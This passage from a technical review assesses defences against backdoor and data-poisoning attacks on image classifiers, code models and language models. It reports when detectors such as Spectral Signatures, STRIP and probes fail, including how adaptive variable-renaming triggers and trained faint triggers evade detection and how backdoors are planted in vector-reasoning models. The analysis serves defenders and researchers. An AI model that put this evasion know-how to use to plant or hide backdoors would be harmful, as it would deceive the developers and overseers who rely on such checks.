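The reviewers also ran more than 3,000 experiments, which included Spectral Signatures but not STRIP, SentiNet, Activation Clustering or SCAn. The table gives the results on CIFAR-100, averaged over attacks and network designs. The second column is calculated from the dataset's 500 training images per class, for attacks with false labels and one target.

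| Poison's share of the training set | Poison's share of the target class | Attack success after Spectral Signatures | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 69.1% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 41.4% | 53.6% |
| 1% | 50% | 63.5% | 57.9% |
| 5% | 83% | 79.6% | 55.0% |
| 20% | 95% | 95.3% | 46.5% |

Tran and colleagues' guarantee covers only poison that makes up less than half of a class, and three of the four poisoning rates behind these poor results fall outside it. On ImageNet-1K, even the lowest rate would add about 6,400 poisoned images to a class of roughly 1,300 clean ones. Attack success on that dataset stayed between 83.5% and 97.7%. The reviewers conclude that large datasets make most defences fragile. For Spectral Signatures, the number of classes may matter more than the size of the dataset, because the same overall percentage of poison makes up a larger share of one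 class when there are more classes.

The loss of accuracy is harder to justify. With no attack at all, the CIFAR-100 networks averaged 69.1% after the defence, while undefended networks averaged between 72.4% and 91.1%, depending on the network design. The reviewers used every method's default settings and acknowledge that this probably understates how well several of them perform, but a defender facing an unknown attack may have no better settings to use. When the reviewers repeated one attack ten times, its success rate varied widely under more than half of the defences, so a single run is weak evidence of how well a defence works.

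The choice of attack can change a detector's result just as much. *TROJANZOO* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested STRIP on eight attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. STRIP caught 99% and 91% of triggered inputs for two of the attacks, but at most 34% for the other six. For an ordinary patch it caught 7%, hardly better than the 5% that random flagging would catch.

Without a defence, all eight attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time. The two that STRIP caught use optimisation to strengthen the trigger's effect, and Pang and colleagues infer that those triggers dominate the blended images. A high attack success rate evidently doesn't guarantee that a trigger still works after blending.

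They then adapted the most detectable attack by training on correctly labelled samples with faint triggers, which work much like cover samples. In one setting this lowered STRIP's detection rate by more than 85 percentage points. But ABS, a method that inspects a model for neurons that strongly push its output towards one class, still detected the backdoor. This is some evidence for combining detectors that rely on different traces, though it comes from only one attack, which wasn't designed to evade both.

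### Why most alarms can be false

For the car that reads 100,000 signs, ten of them with stickers, a false positive rate of 1% means that about 99% of the alarms are false, even if the detector catches every sticker. In general, the share of correct alarms is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where π is the share of inputs with a trigger, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

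For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate has to be about 0.01%. If none of *n* clean inputs raises an alarm, the true rate could still be about 3/*n*, so to show that a detector is this good, a defender needs roughly 30,000 clean inputs without a false alarm. Gao and colleagues used 2,000 for each of their main tests of STRIP. Requiring two detectors with false positive rates of 1% to agree could lower the combined rate to 0.01%, but only if their errors are independent, and an odd but harmless photograph may well set off both.

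False positives are less of a problem when screening a training set. If 250 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 were poisoned, a detector that caught all of them at the same 1% false positive rate would also flag about 498 clean images. About a third of the flagged images would be poisoned, and discarding the clean ones would do little harm.

Inconsistent terms make such comparisons harder. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* defines "false positive rate" as the share of flagged items that are clean. By that definition, the false positive rate of the detector in the car would be 99% rather than 1%.

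### Labels and blends have no exact counterpart in generated text

Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and SCAn start by sorting samples by label. That works for a text classifier, as the test on film reviews showed, but a model that writes free-form text has no short list of labels, because almost every training answer is different.

A defender could put all the answers in one group, but this makes the poison harder to find. If poison makes up 5% of one of ten equal-sized classes, merging the classes reduces its share to about 0.5%. The condition for Spectral Signatures then requires about ten times the squared distance between clean and poisoned samples, even if the clean variance stays the same. That variance would probably grow, because the group now covers every topic in the dataset.

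STRIP has a different problem with text, because superimposing two sentences doesn't produce a meaningful sentence. Gao and colleagues adapted the underlying idea to text classifiers by replacing words instead. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, later described STRIP as specific to vision models, which is true only of the blending.

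The output is the bigger obstacle. STRIP can measure the entropy of the one set of probabilities a classifier produces, but a text generator produces a new set for every word, and many different answers may be correct. ConfGuard, a detector described in *BackFlush* (2026), uses confidence alone, flagging unusually confident answers on the assumption that a trigger makes a backdoored model excessively certain. *BackFlush* notes that ConfGuard becomes impractical when one trigger can lead to several different outputs. A clean model can also be very confident, for example when it completes a famous quotation, so a defender would need to know what confidence is normal for each kind of request.

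### Spectral Signatures on models of code

Some of these problems occur together in code models. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on models that summarize programs or suggest function names. Earlier attacks inserted a line of code that has no effect, either the same line every time or one generated from a fixed grammar. The newer attack renames variables differently in each program. It chooses names that already push a small substitute model towards the attacker's output, so the poisoned examples should look more like genuine examples of that output.

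On the summary task, Spectral Signatures found about 95% of the poison when the trigger was a fixed or grammar-based inserted line, but only 1.4% when it was adaptive names. On the naming task, it found 89.5% with fixed triggers, 74.5% with grammar-based triggers and 29.8% with adaptive triggers. Activation Clustering didn't separate the poison well in any of the three attacks. Three human participants found 100% of the poison with fixed triggers, but only 4.5% with adaptive triggers.

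The later study of Spectral Signatures on code models tested whether different settings would help. Its researchers varied three things:

- **Directions.** They scored samples along between 1 and 50 directions of high variance, instead of the single direction in the original method.
- **Representations.** They took these from either CodeBERT or CodeT5, two widely used code models.
- **Removals.** They discarded 10% or 15% of the data.

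The usual setting for code uses ten directions and removes 1.5 times as much data as the attacker poisoned. The table compares this setting with the best of 28 combinations for each attack on the summary task. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time.

| Trigger | Poison | Attack success, usual setting | Attack success, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
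| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Grammar-based | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammar-based | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Grammar-based | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

The researchers report that the usual setting was suboptimal in six of the nine cases, where the best setting lowered attack success by an average of 41.67 percentage points. Their table shows a reduction in only five of those six. In the sixth, the attack success rate is 0% under both settings. The average reduction over the other five is 50 points.

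Both averages overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers chose the best setting after measuring which one worked, and a defender can't do that without knowing the trigger. The study gives a rule for choosing the number of directions. The evidence for it is strong at 1% poison, where attack success averaged 10.8% with ten or more directions and 97.8% with three or fewer. The study recommends fewer directions at higher poison rates, but the differences there are 6.4 and 1.5 points, well within the reported margins of error.

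It also proposes judging a setting by the share of the remaining data that is clean. That share predicted the final attack success rate much better than the share of poison removed did (rank correlations of 0.76 and 0.31). Computing it requires knowing which samples are poisoned, so it can save researchers some retraining but doesn't give a defender a way to choose a setting.

The results didn't carry over to a newer model, even in the easy cases. When the test was repeated on Qwen2.5-Coder, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, at a 1% poisoning rate, fixed triggers still succeeded 100% of the time with either setting, and grammar-based triggers succeeded 50% of the time with the improved setting.

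### A perfect probe is not a working detector

Some language models now reason in vectors instead of written steps, which leaves no text for a person to check. Parekh (2026), in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, planted backdoors in such models with up to 3 billion parameters. The attacker controls training and replaces the vector for a rare word, the trigger, with a specially trained vector. On maths problems that the 3-billion-parameter model otherwise answered correctly, the trigger produced a wrong answer 99.7% of the time.

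Parekh trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on internal vectors labelled as clean or triggered, and it separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.00). Activation Clustering, which had no such labels, reached 0.555 on a smaller model, where 0.5 is chance. A STRIP-style test also separated the groups too weakly to be useful.

The probe has a much easier task than a defender without labels. Both can use the same representations, but the probe can learn from labelled examples which coordinates the trigger changes. For example, the representations might have 1,000 coordinates, each with a variance of 1 in clean inputs, and the trigger might add 6 to one of them. A probe can learn which coordinate matters and separate the groups almost perfectly. A defender without labels might measure each input's squared distance from the clean mean. For clean inputs this averages 1,000, with a standard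 deviation of about 45. The trigger adds only 36 on average, so the AUROC is about 0.71.

The probe, like the linear classifier that Qi and colleagues trained on the true labels, shows that a trace exists but does not show that a defender could find it. Someone with a good collection of labelled triggered inputs has probably found the trigger already and could search inputs for it.

Parekh also tested three methods that don't use labels on the larger model and reports that all three failed. One of them, which measures distance from a central point, had an AUROC of 0.001, so almost every triggered input looked less suspicious than almost every clean one. Reversing the ranking would give 0.999. This fits Parekh's finding that triggered representations collapse into a tight cluster. The poison in the hidden-trigger test by Saha and colleagues was also unusually typical. A defender with clean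 examples could try flagging inputs unusually close to the centre as well as those unusually far away, but Parekh didn't test this.

Parekh found a simpler check for this attack. The altered word vector stays in the finished model, so a defender with a trustworthy copy of the original vocabulary can compare the model's word vectors against it.

### Whether a trigger uses its own machinery

Qi and colleagues suggested that poisoned samples separate from clean ones partly because the network learns the backdoor as a separate shortcut. In language models this may be only partly true. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters whose backdoors make them switch to another language. It compared the ten attention heads (components that pass information between words) that respond most to the trigger with the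 top ten that normally determine the output language. The reported overlaps correspond to between three and six shared heads.

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over the model's existing components. This doesn't rule out latent separability, because shared components can still produce distinguishable activations. The model can also switch languages without the backdoor, and a backdoor that teaches new behaviour might reuse fewer existing components.

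The detector from Lyons Keenan and colleagues makes many small random changes to the model's weights instead of comparing representations. After each change, it records how well the model still supports its original answer to the suspicious input and how well it performs on a small set of trusted examples. If the input relies on the same mechanisms as the trusted examples, the two measurements should rise and fall together. A weak correlation suggests that other mechanisms produced the answer.

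The detector reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 for each type of language-model backdoor tested, including in models built to hide the backdoor from methods that examine representations. It needs the model's weights, but not labels or a way to blend inputs. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that it works because a stealthy backdoor has to use weight changes that barely affect normal behaviour. The overlap in language-switching models could weaken that assumption, so those backdoors would be a good test of the method.

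### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports conditions in which adding clean data strengthens the effect of poisoned data, which defenders usually expect it to dilute. The researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary number lists made for other users, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

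They found a similar effect with handwritten digits. They first trained a small network normally, then continued training it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch and the label 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The patch made the network read 9.8% of the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 as a 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%. When they instead added 9,000 clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, it fell to 6.2%, so the increase didn't come from having more data.

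The patch almost always worked on the digits 0 to 4, with or without the extra clean images. Adding those images changed the patch's effect on other classes, which made the trigger more dominant. Cover samples are also correctly labelled images, but they make the trigger less dominant.

| Added images | Rule they contradict | Effect on the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 to 4 without the patch | These digits mean 7 | Works on more classes |
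| Cover samples with the trigger, from other classes | The trigger alone means the target class | Works on fewer classes |

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model. Training on poison alone can't distinguish the effect of the trigger from that of the task, since the two always appear together. If the task produces a much larger signal than the trigger, the model attributes the new behaviour to the task. Clean examples of the same task rule this out. The predicted strength of the backdoor is

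L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

where nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants *a* and *c* represent the pull towards the original model's behaviour. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples and a perfect match, L is 3% without clean data, 63% with 5,000 clean examples and 76% with 100,000.

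The match matters in practice too. The German answers disappeared when the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions or removed the names from every prompt. The language experiments used small models and, with few exceptions, a method that trains only a small set of added weights, so the effect in larger models is still uncertain. The effect also isn't universal, since one of the models learned to answer in German from poisoned lists alone once there were about 50,000 of them.

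A company might screen each contributor's data separately and find no backdoor, but once it combines the files, clean data from one contributor could activate poison from another. This affects any detector that trains a network on suspect data and then inspects it. Clarke and colleagues didn't run Activation Clustering or Spectral Signatures, but a defender who uses either should train the inspected network on the combined data. Standard traffic-sign tests already do this, because their training sets contain plenty of stop signs without stickers.
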